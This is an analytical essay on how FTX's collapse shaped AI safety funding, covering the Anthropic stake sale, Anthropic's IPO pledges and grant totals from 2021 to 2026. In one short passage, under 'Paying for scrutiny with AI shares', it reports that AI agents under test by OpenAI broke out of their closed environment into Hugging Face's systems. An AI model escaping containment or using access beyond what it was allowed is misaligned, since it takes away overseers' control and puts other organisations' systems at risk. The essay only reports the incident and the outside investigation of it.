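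Four years after FTX failed, an AI safety funder renewed the field's association with it. In November 2026, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported that the funder Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research and a convicted fraudster, as an administrator. The hire caused considerable uproar.

The US government has also attacked EA. The Department of War posted that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a White House memo accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", according to *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch EA, replied that most people familiar with its ideas support it. Neither quote mentions Bankman-Fried. They present EA as unpatriotic and out of touch, which politicians could have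 done without FTX.

The scandal did not shut AI safety out of government either. Open Philanthropy's policy lead listed an international network of AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and a draft EU code of practice as examples of progress on AI risk. Much of this came after the collapse. He credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, where a damaged public image would matter least. The scandal may have prevented other successes, but there is no good way to count them.

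### The OpenAI board crisis

The FTX scandal and a later crisis at OpenAI both shaped how people saw AI safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. Some of the directors who removed him had ties to EA, and many observers blamed the movement's fears about AI for his dismissal.

Rethink Priorities began its second survey less than a month later, when this was fresh in people's minds. Even so, of the 304 members who explained their dissatisfaction with EA, 13% (about 40 people) named FTX as a very important reason and only 4% (about 12) named OpenAI, so FTX clearly did more harm inside EA.

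The order may be different among AI executives, investors and officials. FTX was a cryptocurrency fraud by a man who funded AI safety, while the OpenAI crisis was a fight over who controlled a leading AI company. An executive deciding whether to put a safety advocate on a board had more reason to think of the OpenAI crisis than of FTX.

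## FTX's investment in Anthropic and the wealth that followed

Anthropic kept FTX's $500 million because it had given shares in return, whereas the Future Fund's grantees had given nothing. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares, which would have been worth tens of billions of dollars by late 2026. By then, Anthropic's founders and staff had promised to give away several times that amount. FTX may therefore have affected AI safety more through this one investment than through all its grants.

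### Who bought the shares

The estate sold its stake, by then about 8% of Anthropic, in two rounds in 2024. In the first round, 24 buyers paid $884 million for 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of the stake, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An investment company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought more than half of those shares for about $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had once worked, paid about $100 million. Unchained, a crypto news site, also listed the Ford Foundation, a charity, among the buyers.

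The remaining shares sold for $452 million a few months later, as BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* reported. The venture capital firm G Squared bought about a third of them. Both sales work out at roughly $30 a share, compared with the about $11 that FTX had paid, and together they raised $1.34 billion. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, attributes the whole $1.34 billion purchase to Jane Street, but that figure is the total from all the buyers.

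The money went towards repaying FTX's customers, whose accounts were $8 billion short when the exchange failed. The Anthropic shares covered about a sixth of that. Cryptocurrency prices had also recovered, and in early 2024 a lawyer for the estate told the court that repaying everyone in full was within reach. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* pointed out that this raised questions about the estate's clawback lawsuits, which are harder to justify if nobody has lost money. The investment in Anthropic may therefore have slightly helped nonprofits that feared having to return their grants.

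### The fortune FTX supposedly lost

FTX owned 7.84% of Anthropic by 2024. At $965 billion, the company's valuation before it went public, a 7.84% stake would be worth a little over $75 billion, which makes the sale look like a huge mistake. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) made the same calculation using a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but noted that it ignored later dilution.

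When a company raises money by issuing new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the whole. This dilution had already cut FTX's stake from about 13.5% to 7.84% before the estate sold anything, and Anthropic has raised far more money since.

The share counts give a better estimate, about a third of the popular figure. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese account of the investment, says FTX held 44.5 million shares. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) valued the same holding at $43.28 billion when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. That implies 445 million shares, so Anthropic must have split each share into ten. The company had about 16.9 billion shares in mid-2026, so FTX's holding would have been about 2.6% of them, worth $25 billion at the $965 billion valuation.

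Even $25 billion was never available for grants. FTX's customers wanted their money in November 2022, when the shares were worth far less than the shortfall. Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling, but keeping the shares would have made the customers' repayment depend on one young company. If the shares had then risen enough, customers and other creditors would still have been repaid first. Any surplus might have gone to FTX's own investors, such as Sequoia Capital, which had also lost their money.

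### Did Anthropic need FTX?

Anthropic had the $500 million before FTX collapsed in November 2022 and kept it afterwards, so the collapse only changed who owned the shares. When people call Anthropic FTX's lasting mark on the field, they are describing an effect of Bankman-Fried's investment rather than of the collapse.

There is a good case that Bankman-Fried's money mattered to Anthropic. According to Huxiu, the company had about 40 employees and had not yet released Claude when he invested. Its previous funding round, in May 2021, had raised $124 million from a group led by Jaan Tallinn that included Dustin Moskovitz. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million raised in the next round, which was 71% of the total from both rounds. Grigera Naón, citing the *New York Times*, reports that mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei and that the two men shared a concern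 about powerful AI. It's not obvious who else would have invested that much in Anthropic before ChatGPT was released.

On the other hand, Anthropic has had no trouble raising money since. Amazon now owns nearly 15% of it and Google about 14% (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calculated from the company's accounts that it had raised $141 billion before going public. FTX contributed less than 0.4% of that. But most of those investors arrived after Claude existed, so their investments don't show who would have funded its development.

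Anthropic might also have raised the money from other investors on worse terms. If they had paid only half of FTX's price per share, Anthropic would have had to issue twice as many shares to raise the same $500 million, and its existing owners would have ended up with about 12% less of the company. The founders' charitable pledges would now be worth about $13 billion less. That is about 400 times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety, though only part of the $13 billion would have gone to that field.

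So the investment could have had a large effect even if Anthropic would have survived without it, though not necessarily a good one. Oliver Habryka worries that people concerned about AI risk have sped up AI development, and anyone who shares that worry would count FTX's money among the causes.

### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October 2026, and the shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion and valuing itself at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the promised donations, which add up to about $248 billion at that price:

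| Source | Value at $83 a share | Obstacles to spending it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | $46 billion | The company matches only what employees pledge |
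| Pledges by the seven co-founders | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

The employee and matching figures come from a *TechCrunch* estimate made at about $95 a share, scaled down here to $83. About half the staff take part in the scheme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge.

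The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many founders keep their shares to retain control of their companies, but Anthropic's co-founders have less need to do so. According to the filing, a single special share with no economic value gives them 50.1% of most shareholder votes, which they would keep even if they gave away their ordinary shares.

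In May 2026, before the filing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the philanthropic assets of Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation at about $370 billion. Spending 10% of that each year would add $37 billion to annual American philanthropy, and she thought the figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. But spending 5% a year, roughly the minimum that American law requires of private foundations, would yield only $18.5 billion, and many employees will use donor-advised funds, which have no minimum. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes a historian of philanthropy who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

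Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also seeking donations from Anthropic's staff, and the company's recent commitments include $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs. But the AI safety field is small enough that a minor share would transform it. Three percent of Ransohoff's $37 billion would be about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving was expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

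Some of the money is already going into politics. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That donation is larger than all of the Future Fund's traceable AI safety grants combined.

### Paying for scrutiny with AI shares

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood relies on philanthropy, including a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

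That grant came mostly from a Facebook fortune, but the next wave of donors will give away shares in the companies that groups like Redwood examine. TNW warned that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just as checking them became more important.

If AI shares fell, the field would have less money. It would need more after a serious accident, but if the shares fell because AI progress had stalled, there would be less danger to guard against. Donors can protect their grantees in either case by selling their AI shares early and putting the proceeds into other investments.

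Selling their shares also reduces the risk that donors will avoid funding work that costs them money. If a researcher finds a flaw that delays Anthropic's next model, donors who still hold Anthropic shares could lose money. For this reason, some forum writers expect these donors to favour technical research over campaigns to halt AI development. Their suspicion is reasonable, though many of the donors joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI.

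The field's older donors also have financial ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and most of its money still comes from other sources. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budget may depend partly on the company's success.

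### Is the field repeating its mistake?

FTX's money came from one business and mostly from one man. The new money belongs to thousands of people, who will disagree about what to fund. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expects medium-sized donors to play an outsize role. But most of the newly wealthy hold the same shares, so a charity with 50 donors from Anthropic could cope if one of them lost interest but would have little protection if the company failed.

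The share price has been volatile. It fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December it touched $124.17 before dropping to $114.44 the same morning, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, so the value of their combined pledges ranged from $99 billion to $167 billion in under two weeks.

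Still, a volatile share price is much less dangerous than FTX's collapse. If Anthropic lost half its value, donors who hold its shares would still have half their money, whereas FTX's donors had nothing left to give. Anthropic also publishes audited accounts, which FTX's grantees did not have. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. A slump in demand for AI could therefore hurt it badly.

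The legal position is better too, because Anthropic's shareholders own what they are promising to give. If they donate shares while solvent, a later fall in the share price gives nobody a general right to claw the donation back. The main legal risk now is that a founder could withdraw a pledge before making the gift.

The closest parallel with 2022 is the temptation to spend money before it arrives. Many people changed careers that year because of FTX's plans, and some organisations are again preparing for a boom. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected far more money for global health in future. Berger said it might grow a lot because it wanted "to spend faster in response to these trends". A funder with billions of dollars of its own can absorb the mistake if the expected money doesn't arrive.

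Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but most restrictions on the rest could last until mid-May 2027. A small AI safety group that hires researchers in December on the promise of an employee's donation may have to find five months of salaries elsewhere. If the promised donation is from a founder, the group could be waiting until November 2027.

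## The case that the damage was brief or even useful

AI safety groups found money to replace FTX's without waiting for Anthropic's shareholders to donate. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the field in August 2026 alone, 11 times the total of the Future Fund's known AI safety grants. On this view, the collapse gave the field a bad year or so, and larger sums have long since replaced the lost funding. A bolder version is that the collapse helped AI safety by ending a spell of careless spending before more organisations came to rely on stolen money.

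### Funding from 2021 to 2026

No single count covers the whole period, so the table below combines three. McAleese's totals come mainly from grant databases and cover only AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) totals cover all causes. They come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page for years up to 2024 and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) for 2025. SFF's 2026 figure is the sum of the awards it has listed so far. The last column comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means courses, mentoring and other ways of bringing people into the field.

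| Year | AI safety grants (McAleese) | SFF, all causes | Coefficient Giving, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $91M | $19.4M | no figure |
| 2022 | $117M, including $32M from the Future Fund | $18.1M | no figure |
| 2023 | $80M | $42.3M | no figure |
| 2024 | $111M | $24.0M | $168M |
| 2025 | no figure | $34.9M | $351M |
| 2026 | no figure | about $63M | over $1 billion (expected) |

Some grants appear in more than one column, so adding across a row would count them twice.

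By McAleese's figures, the worst of the shortage lasted about a year. Funding fell by $37 million in 2023 and had nearly returned to its 2022 level by 2024. The three long-standing funders gave about $81 million in 2024, almost the same as the year before. The other $30 million, close to the Future Fund's $32 million, came mainly from the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute. Part of the rebound, though, comes from counting more sources. The 2023 total leaves out $10 million that the National Science Foundation had planned to spend on AI safety that year, and including it would make the dip shallower.

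SFF did the most to limit the fall in funding. By McAleese's count, its AI safety grants rose from about $7 million in 2022 to $30 million in 2023. Its total grants for all causes grew less steeply, even including $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants. If both counts are right, AI's share of SFF's money rose from 39% to 71%, and more than half of the extra $23 million came from that shift rather than from bigger rounds.

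Tallinn had a reason to give more that predated the collapse. In 2020 he pledged that each year for five years he would donate at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the Ethereum cryptocurrency. The minimum was $14.4 million for 2021, when he gave $22 million (Tallinn, 2022, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*). By 2024 it had risen to $42 million, and he gave $51 million (Tallinn, 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). His 2024 donations were more than double the SFF rounds announced that year, so the table understates his support.

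### Why one funder has two totals for 2024

McAleese found $63.6 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, but the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, puts its commitments for that year at $168 million. Most of the difference probably comes from what each counts as AI safety. In its review of 2024, Coefficient Giving said it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research. That leaves nearly $120 million for security and fieldbuilding, much of which McAleese's narrower definition may exclude.

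The database he used also generally left out grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. McAleese last updated his figures in January 2025, when the database might not yet have included grants from late 2024. Nobody has published a reconciliation of the two totals, so how much each factor contributed to the difference is a guess.

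By the funder's own count, its AI giving doubled in 2025 and is on course to nearly triple in 2026. Because of the mismatch, comparing $63.6 million for 2024 with $351 million for 2025 exaggerates the recovery, making giving appear to have risen more than fivefold in a year.

The 2026 total also includes money that grantees will spend over several years. For example, Coefficient Giving staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Even so, funding has grown so much since 2022 that, at $1 billion a year, Coefficient Giving commits the equivalent of the Future Fund's $32 million about every 12 days.

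### What became of the Future Fund's grantees

Funding can recover even if the organisations that lost FTX's support close. The table below shows what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) later awarded to some of the Future Fund's AI safety grantees and to two groups that support or promote such work. The 2023 figures come from SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) and its second-half announcement (2023). For the Center for AI Safety, the FTX figure is the sum the bankruptcy managers considered reclaiming.

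| Grantee | From FTX | SFF awards, 2023 | SFF awards, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5M | $931,000 | $135,000 |
| Ought | $5M | $358,000 | none |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2M | $2.1M | $3.2M |
| ALTER | $520,000 | $340,000 | none |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | none | $227,000 |
| AI Impacts | $250,000 | $341,000 | $351,000 |
| Good Ancestors | $75,000 | none | $532,000 |

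SFF is only one funder, so a small award from it doesn't mean an organisation is small. The Center for AI Safety received $22,000 from SFF's first round of 2023, but Open Philanthropy gave it $5.16 million in November 2022 and another $4 million in April 2023. Within six months of the collapse, the center had received more new money than FTX's managers were considering reclaiming.

Ought, which received the largest AI regrant, got far less from SFF than from the Future Fund. Its research assistant, Elicit, became a separate company in 2023, so the product survived without depending on grants to Ought.

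AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about the future of AI, received nearly the same amount from SFF in 2023 and 2026. AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, was still running. Good Ancestors, an Australian group that began with a $75,000 regrant, has grown. ALTER, a research and advocacy group, seems to have shrunk, at least in its funding from SFF, which gave it $60,000 outright in 2025 and nothing in 2026.

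Lightcone survived both the loss of FTX and the later withdrawal of Good Ventures. In 2026 it received $3 million from Moskovitz himself through SFF.

The effects on academic grants are harder to trace. The Future Fund awarded $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. It also awarded $800,000 to Anca Dragan and $600,000 to Sergey Levine, both at Berkeley. A university group rarely closes when one grant ends. The professor stays employed, and any damage shows up in students choosing other topics. Olle Häggström of Chalmers University in Sweden, whom the Future Fund had awarded $380,000, was helping to decide SFF's grants by the first half of 2023.

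Several other grants paid for prizes or short courses that were never meant to last. Few of the organisations that were meant to last seem to have failed outright, but surviving organisations are also the easiest to find in a 2026 list of grants.

### Did the easy money need to end?

In the spring of 2022, some members of the EA community were already complaining that money was being spent too freely. The Future Fund made grants that were easy to mock, including $150,000 towards the memoir of Moncef Slaoui, who had directed the US government's Covid vaccine programme, and $900,000 for blogging prizes. It also paid regrantors partly according to how much they gave away, which rewarded spending for its own sake.

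But neither of those was an AI safety grant, and the FTX Future Fund was choosier than its reputation suggests. Its open call rejected 82% of the applications that its first reviewers thought deserved fairly close consideration. In June 2022 it rated its record on avoiding waste "better than expected, but too early to tell". Fast decisions also had benefits. A regrantor found a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended a grant, which the fund approved within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm.

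A better argument that the collapse was useful is that a later one would have hurt more people. FTX was spending its customers' money, so it was likely to fail eventually. If it had lasted until November 2024, with the Future Fund giving AI safety $77 million a year, the two-year clawback window would have covered about $154 million of AI safety grants instead of about $32 million. More organisations would also have hired staff they could not keep.

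This is a good reason to prefer a collapse in 2022 to one in 2024. It doesn't show that the field was better off than if FTX had been an honest business or had never offered any money.

A second argument is that extra money in 2022 would not have achieved much. Coefficient Giving has said that it was slow to expand technical safety grants partly because it was disappointed with the results of earlier ones. McAleese concluded that the field was also short of experienced researchers and leaders who could act as mentors. More money from FTX could not have produced those people quickly. MATS accepted only about 60 of its 460 applicants in the summer of 2023, although it cost less than $1 million to run.

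However, disappointing results before 2022 are a poor guide to what the missing money could have bought in 2023. Better AI models were making technical research more valuable, as Coefficient Giving later conceded.

### Did anyone become more careful?

If the shock improved discipline, we would expect organisations to now check donors more closely, keep larger reserves and leave money they have not yet received out of their plans. People did draw these lessons. After the collapse, one EA member argued that large published estimates of the movement's wealth had led people to treat pledges as money already received, and that some had made decisions on that basis. The writer wanted such estimates to describe other possible futures as well, and wanted EA organisations to hire more experienced staff.

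There is much less evidence of what organisations did. No published survey compares AI safety groups' reserves or checks on donors before and after FTX. Better checks might not have helped much, since FTX's professional investors also missed the fraud. Reserves are more useful because they protect a group against any donor's failure, including one nobody foresaw.

The best-documented change is the matching programme that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2025. SFF promises some grantees extra money only if they raise money elsewhere, for example $2 for every $1 from other donors. SFF's aims include a wider range of funders and more robust fundraising by grantees. In 2026, about $9 million of Tallinn's $34 million in SFF awards appears to have taken this form. METR received $775,000 outright, and a further $1.4 million seems to depend on matching.

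Tallinn himself called the programme an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF funds were "getting ridiculously contested". FTX may have contributed to that shortage of money, but he didn't mention it. A matching pledge may also never be paid, so a group that budgets for the full amount is repeating the mistake people made in 2022.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is generally cautious when estimating how much it will give. It estimated $10 million for its first round of 2023 and gave $21 million. For 2026 it estimated $20 million to $40 million, and the awards since listed total $63 million. An applicant who relies on these estimates is more likely to be pleasantly surprised than left without funding. But SFF also gave more than it had estimated in both its 2020 rounds, before FTX collapsed, so it didn't learn this caution from the collapse.

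Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has moved in the opposite direction. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an AI safety institute 12 days after first speaking with him. It often encourages grantees to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries. It is also building up the field partly to prepare for new donors, though it says it doesn't know how much they will give or when.

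Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That matches the lower estimate of the Future Fund's total commitments across all causes. If the lesson of 2022 was to grow slowly, the field is no longer following it.

Slower grantmaking may be the wrong lesson to draw from the collapse. It would not have saved FTX, which failed because of what it did with customers' deposits. A funder that has the money can reasonably decide quickly. The danger is that grantees will hire more staff than they can keep without future donors.

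### Who missed the recovery

Small grants returned more slowly than one would conclude from the totals, and many people never got one. Lightspeed Grants gave $9.6 million, almost twice what it had planned and close to the $11 million that Future Fund regrantors had given AI projects by June 2022. But it funded only about 90 of its roughly 600 applicants, and people who lost FTX money in November 2022 had to support themselves until new grants were available.

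The LTFF, the main fund for individuals, then kept shrinking. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that it had paid out $12.2 million in the 16 months from January 2022, or about $9 million a year. It granted $6.7 million in 2023 and $5.4 million in 2024, when it had planned to spend $8.4 million. By 2026 it was granting about $3 million a year. Other programmes now make small grants too, so individuals have lost less than the drop in LTFF grants suggests. The field's total funding grew rapidly over the same period, which hides this decline.

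A stable total can hide failures outside AI as well. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) found that Open Philanthropy's funding for other catastrophic risks had held roughly steady, but a reader replied that this didn't match what was happening to well-known groups. The reader's examples included ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster and had cut back drastically. SFF gave ALLFED $1.16 million in early 2023 and $30,000 in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* notes that many earlier grantees had switched mainly or entirely to AI. The growth in AI safety funding therefore includes some money and people that other causes lost.

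The recovery also came largely through one funder. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025, while SFF's announced rounds grew by $11 million. SFF was long the main alternative, but Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving, supplied about $29 million of its $63 million in 2026 awards. He provided about two-thirds of SFF's award to AI Impacts that year.

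The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has published a study of what happened to the individuals who received the Future Fund's many grants below $50,000. A search of later grant lists and staff pages may find those who stayed in AI safety but not those who went back to their old careers, so it will always make the recovery look more complete than it was.

Later money also could not fully make up for the shortage in 2023. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. By the same reasoning, the $37 million drop in 2023 did more harm than an equal increase in 2025 could undo. Coefficient Giving now sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and some of the missing people may be those who couldn't get a grant in 2023.

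## What else changed at the same time, and what to compare with

Much of the disagreement about FTX's effect on the field comes from people comparing 2023 with different things. Someone who had lived on AI safety grants since 2019 would naturally compare it with 2021, while someone who quit a job in the spring of 2022 because of the Future Fund's plans would compare it with the money the fund had seemed likely to give. They could agree on every figure and still disagree about how bad 2023 was.

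### Three baselines for 2023

AI safety received about $80 million from its three long-standing funders in 2023. The table sets that against three baselines.

| Baseline | AI safety grants | 2023 by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $91M | 12% lower |
| 2022, including the Future Fund | $117M | 32% lower |
| The path FTX promised | $125M to $180M | 36% to 56% lower |

The last row is the roughest estimate. A 2023 overview of EA funding estimated that the collapse had reduced funding across all causes by several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what people had expected a year earlier. If that means $300 million to $500 million, and AI safety would have received the same 15% to 20% share of it as it had of the Future Fund's 2022 commitments, the field would have received $45 million to $100 million a year on top of the $80 million it actually got.

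Funding in 2023 was $11 million lower than in 2021, a gap small enough that the timing of a few large Open Philanthropy grants could explain it. The drop from 2022 was a serious setback, and the field might have had twice as much money in 2023 if the promised funding had arrived.

A simple comparison with 2021 understates the fall in funding. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between 2021 and 2023, so the real drop was closer to 22%. The number of people in the field also grew. If it grew by 21% to 28% a year, funding per person fell by 40% to 46%, before adjusting for inflation.

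Using 2022 as the baseline has the opposite problem, because spending was exceptionally high that year. Without the Future Fund's $32 million, some of which may never have reached anyone, the 2022 total was $85 million, and it fell only 6% the following year.

The funding path FTX promised is a fair measure of disappointment, since people made decisions based on it, but a poor measure of what the field could have had, because FTX could not honestly have paid for it. The comparison also depends on whether the path stays fixed. If it stays at $180 million a year, the field has probably passed it by now, since Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants alone came to more than $140 million in 2025. If the path is instead recalculated each year by adding FTX's missing share to whatever other funders give, there will always be a shortfall, however much funding the field receives.

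### What "no collapse" could mean

The collapse harmed AI safety if the field would have done better without it, but "without it" could mean that FTX was honest, that its fraud came to light later, or that FTX never existed.

An honest FTX would have been smaller, because it could not have spent its customers' deposits, and cryptocurrency prices fell steeply in 2022 anyway. Nobody knows how much it could have afforded to give. If it had given at a quarter of the Future Fund's actual pace, AI safety would have received about $19 million a year, more than the LTFF gave in 2023 but less than SFF. It would have been a useful extra funder, especially for people who needed small grants quickly, but it would not have rivalled Open Philanthropy. The argument that the field lost a second major donor depends on an honest FTX having the same budget as the real one. An honest exchange might have grown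 into that role when cryptocurrency prices recovered, though it might have been unable to invest $500 million in Anthropic.

If the fraud had come to light in, say, late 2024, the crash would have been larger and would have exposed far more grants to clawbacks. Bankman-Fried would also have had longer to make himself the public face of AI safety. But the field would have been better able to rescue the grantees, so each lost dollar might have been easier to replace. When FTX actually collapsed, Open Philanthropy's assets were near their low point and it was very short of grantmakers. Two years later, its assets had partly recovered and it was about to expand its technical safety team.

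If FTX had never existed, nobody would have quit a job because of the Future Fund's plans, and the field would have had no scandal to recover from. But the projects that spent their grants before November 2022 might never have started, and Anthropic would have needed another lead investor. If the other funders had given the same amounts, AI safety funding would have fallen from $85 million to $80 million, and few people would have called that a crisis.

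They might not have given the same amounts, though. *EA Funds: a simple analysis of grants* suggests that FTX's arrival allowed Open Philanthropy to give more to EA Funds, which runs the LTFF. If that is right, FTX indirectly caused some of the LTFF's growth up to 2022, and without FTX the fund would have had less to lose.

The right comparison depends on the complaint. People who gave up careers in 2022 and then found no funding were harmed by FTX's rise as much as by its fall, so their situation should be compared with a world without FTX. A researcher who misses fast small grants is comparing the present with a world where FTX was honest. It would be inconsistent to credit FTX with the Anthropic investment but blame the stranded careers on the collapse alone.

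### Why the largest funder raised its bar

Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar is the best-documented effect of the collapse on people who had never received FTX money, but FTX was only part of the reason for it.

As FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave three reasons why the bar for funding would have to rise. Projects that had relied on FTX would now need money from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's own capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. And the longtermist community was growing, Open Philanthropy's spending was already rising, and Karnofsky expected both trends to continue. The last two pressures would have existed even if FTX had not collapsed.

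Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would consider FTX grantees who worked in its focus areas alongside everyone else, but he did not promise to rescue them. Some readers wanted more. One suggested asking the Future Fund's team which of its grants it was most enthusiastic about, so that the judgement behind them wasn't wasted. Another preferred three-month exit grants to help people move on from projects that weren't good enough to continue.

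Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the stranded projects mattered. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) estimated that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grantmaking would meet the new bar, with a range of 40% to 70%. Open Philanthropy recommended about $400 million in grants in 2021 and $650 million in 2022, and about 30% of its giving up to then had been longtermist. That implies roughly $255 million in longtermist grants over the 18 months that Karnofsky's team ranked.

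The Future Fund had committed between $160 million and $210 million. If all of its projects had applied to Open Philanthropy, were about as good as Open Philanthropy's own, and had to share an unchanged budget, that budget would have covered 55% to 61% of the combined total. The stranded projects alone could therefore explain nearly the whole change.

The Future Fund's commitments probably didn't all need replacing, because many of the projects had already received their money or were prizes and short courses that needed no renewal. If only half of the commitments needed replacing, Open Philanthropy could have funded 71% to 76% of the total. The growth of the community is the obvious candidate to explain the rest, though FTX's money had attracted some of the newcomers.

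### Falling markets

Falling share prices had reduced Open Philanthropy's funds well before FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) reported in July that Open Philanthropy's available assets had dropped by about 40% since the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy cut the amount it planned to give to GiveWell's recommended charities that year from $500 million to $350 million. GiveWell also said that year that it expected to be short of money, partly because of falling markets. Open Philanthropy announced its 2022 cut four months before FTX failed, though *EA Funds: a simple analysis of grants* partly blames FTX for the abandoned plan to give $500 million a year.

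By the end of the year the assets had lost almost half their value, according to Open Philanthropy. They were still about a third below their 2021 level when it reviewed its giving to GiveWell in 2023. By early 2024 they had regained half of the loss, which put them at about three-quarters of the peak.

It is less clear how much this hurt AI safety. Berger and Favaloro explained why a fall in assets should affect some causes more than others. A bednet charity can spend another $10 million almost as effectively as the last $10 million by moving on to a district with slightly less malaria. Many such grants are therefore close to the funding bar, and a small rise in the bar excludes a lot of them. Only a few specialists can do research, so the first $10 million may do much more good than the next $10 million, which leaves few grants near the bar. Technical AI safety looks more like malaria drug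 research than bednet distribution. On this reasoning, a fall in the stock market should have cut Open Philanthropy's global health grants more than its AI grants.

Open Philanthropy's spending also showed little sign of following its donors' wealth from year to year. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (Sempere, 2022) plotted its annual giving against Bloomberg's estimates of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune and found no obvious relationship. Those estimates aren't a very good guide, since Karnofsky said that public estimates left out money already held in foundations and that Meta shares made up less of the portfolio than some people assumed. A funder that plans decades ahead also has reason to smooth out its spending, so a loss might take years to affect it.

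The market fall did not force Open Philanthropy to cut its AI safety grants in 2023, because even with less capital it could have afforded to spend more on longtermist causes. But the fall may have made it more reluctant to expand those grants, which would have mattered a good deal to projects that had lost FTX funding.

### Nineteen days in November

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Annual figures cannot separate the effects of two events 19 days apart. Monthly figures would help little more, because a grant usually follows weeks or months of discussion.

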